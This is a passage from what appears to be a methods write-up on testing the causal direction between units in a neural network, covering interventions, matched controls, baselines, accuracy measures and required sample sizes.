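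For each intervention, the experimenter replaces the earlier unit's value with its value on another randomly chosen text, reruns the network, and divides the change in the later unit by that unit's standard deviation. Almost every unit in a dense network has some tiny effect on later ones, so the experimenter needs a threshold. An average absolute change above 0.1 could count as an effect and one below 0.01 as no effect, with the pairs in between left out. To guard against unusual states and compensation, an effect should also appear when the experimenter sets the earlier unit to its average and when they reduce it by 10%. If the nodes are learned directions, patching the whole state should also have an effect.

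| Pair | Effect of changing the first unit on the second | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier unit and later unit | Clear | Arrow to the later unit |
| Control from the earlier unit's layer and the same later unit | None | No arrow |
| Two units at the same layer and position | Impossible | No arrow |
| Earlier unit and later unit, with injected noise | Clear | Arrow to the later unit |

All pairs should be statistically dependent, because "no arrow" is too easy an answer for independent pairs. The control in the second row should have an average activation within a factor of two of the earlier unit's, as in the study by Cho and colleagues, and should match the earlier unit's correlation with the later unit. The last row is a check that the test works when its assumptions hold, so the experimenter should also record the inputs that the two units share.

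The second row matters most because units in later layers may differ from those in earlier ones in how often they are active or in the shape of their distributions. A test could infer the order of the layers from these differences without detecting any influence. Such a test would draw arrows to the later unit as often for the controls as for the real pairs.

The baselines are simple rules for picking which unit in a pair is the cause. One picks the unit with the lower variance before rescaling, and another picks the unit that is more often zero. A third combines such properties in a classifier trained on pairs from other layers. A regression that is given the order of the layers is a useful baseline for testing whether an arrow exists, but not for testing its direction.

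Accuracy on real pairs is not enough to judge a direction test, because the test may also draw arrows for controls, where any arrow is wrong. Suppose there are 200 real pairs and 200 controls. A test that must choose a direction for every pair, and is right on 60% of the real pairs, draws 400 arrows, of which 120 (30%) are correct. Another test draws arrows for only 60 real pairs, 54 of them correct, and for 10 controls. Of its 70 arrows, 54 (77%) are correct.

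A successful test would meet three conditions:

- On the real pairs it decides, its accuracy is significantly better than chance and than the best baseline.
- It draws arrows for no more than about 5% of the controls.
- Both results hold in a second network.

A report of a direction test's accuracy should also give the share of real pairs that the test decides. The simplest interval in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent trials for a margin of ±ε with error rate δ. To distinguish an accuracy of 60% from chance at δ = 0.05, the test must therefore decide about 185 real pairs. If the experimenter compares ten tests and divides δ by ten, each test must decide about 300. No unit should appear in more than one of these pairs, because pairs that share a unit are not independent.

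An accuracy of 20% would also count as failure, even though reversing every answer would give 80%. The exact reversal on active samples shows how a test can be wrong this consistently. Reversing the test's answers would make it a rule fitted to this network, and that rule would need to be checked on another network.
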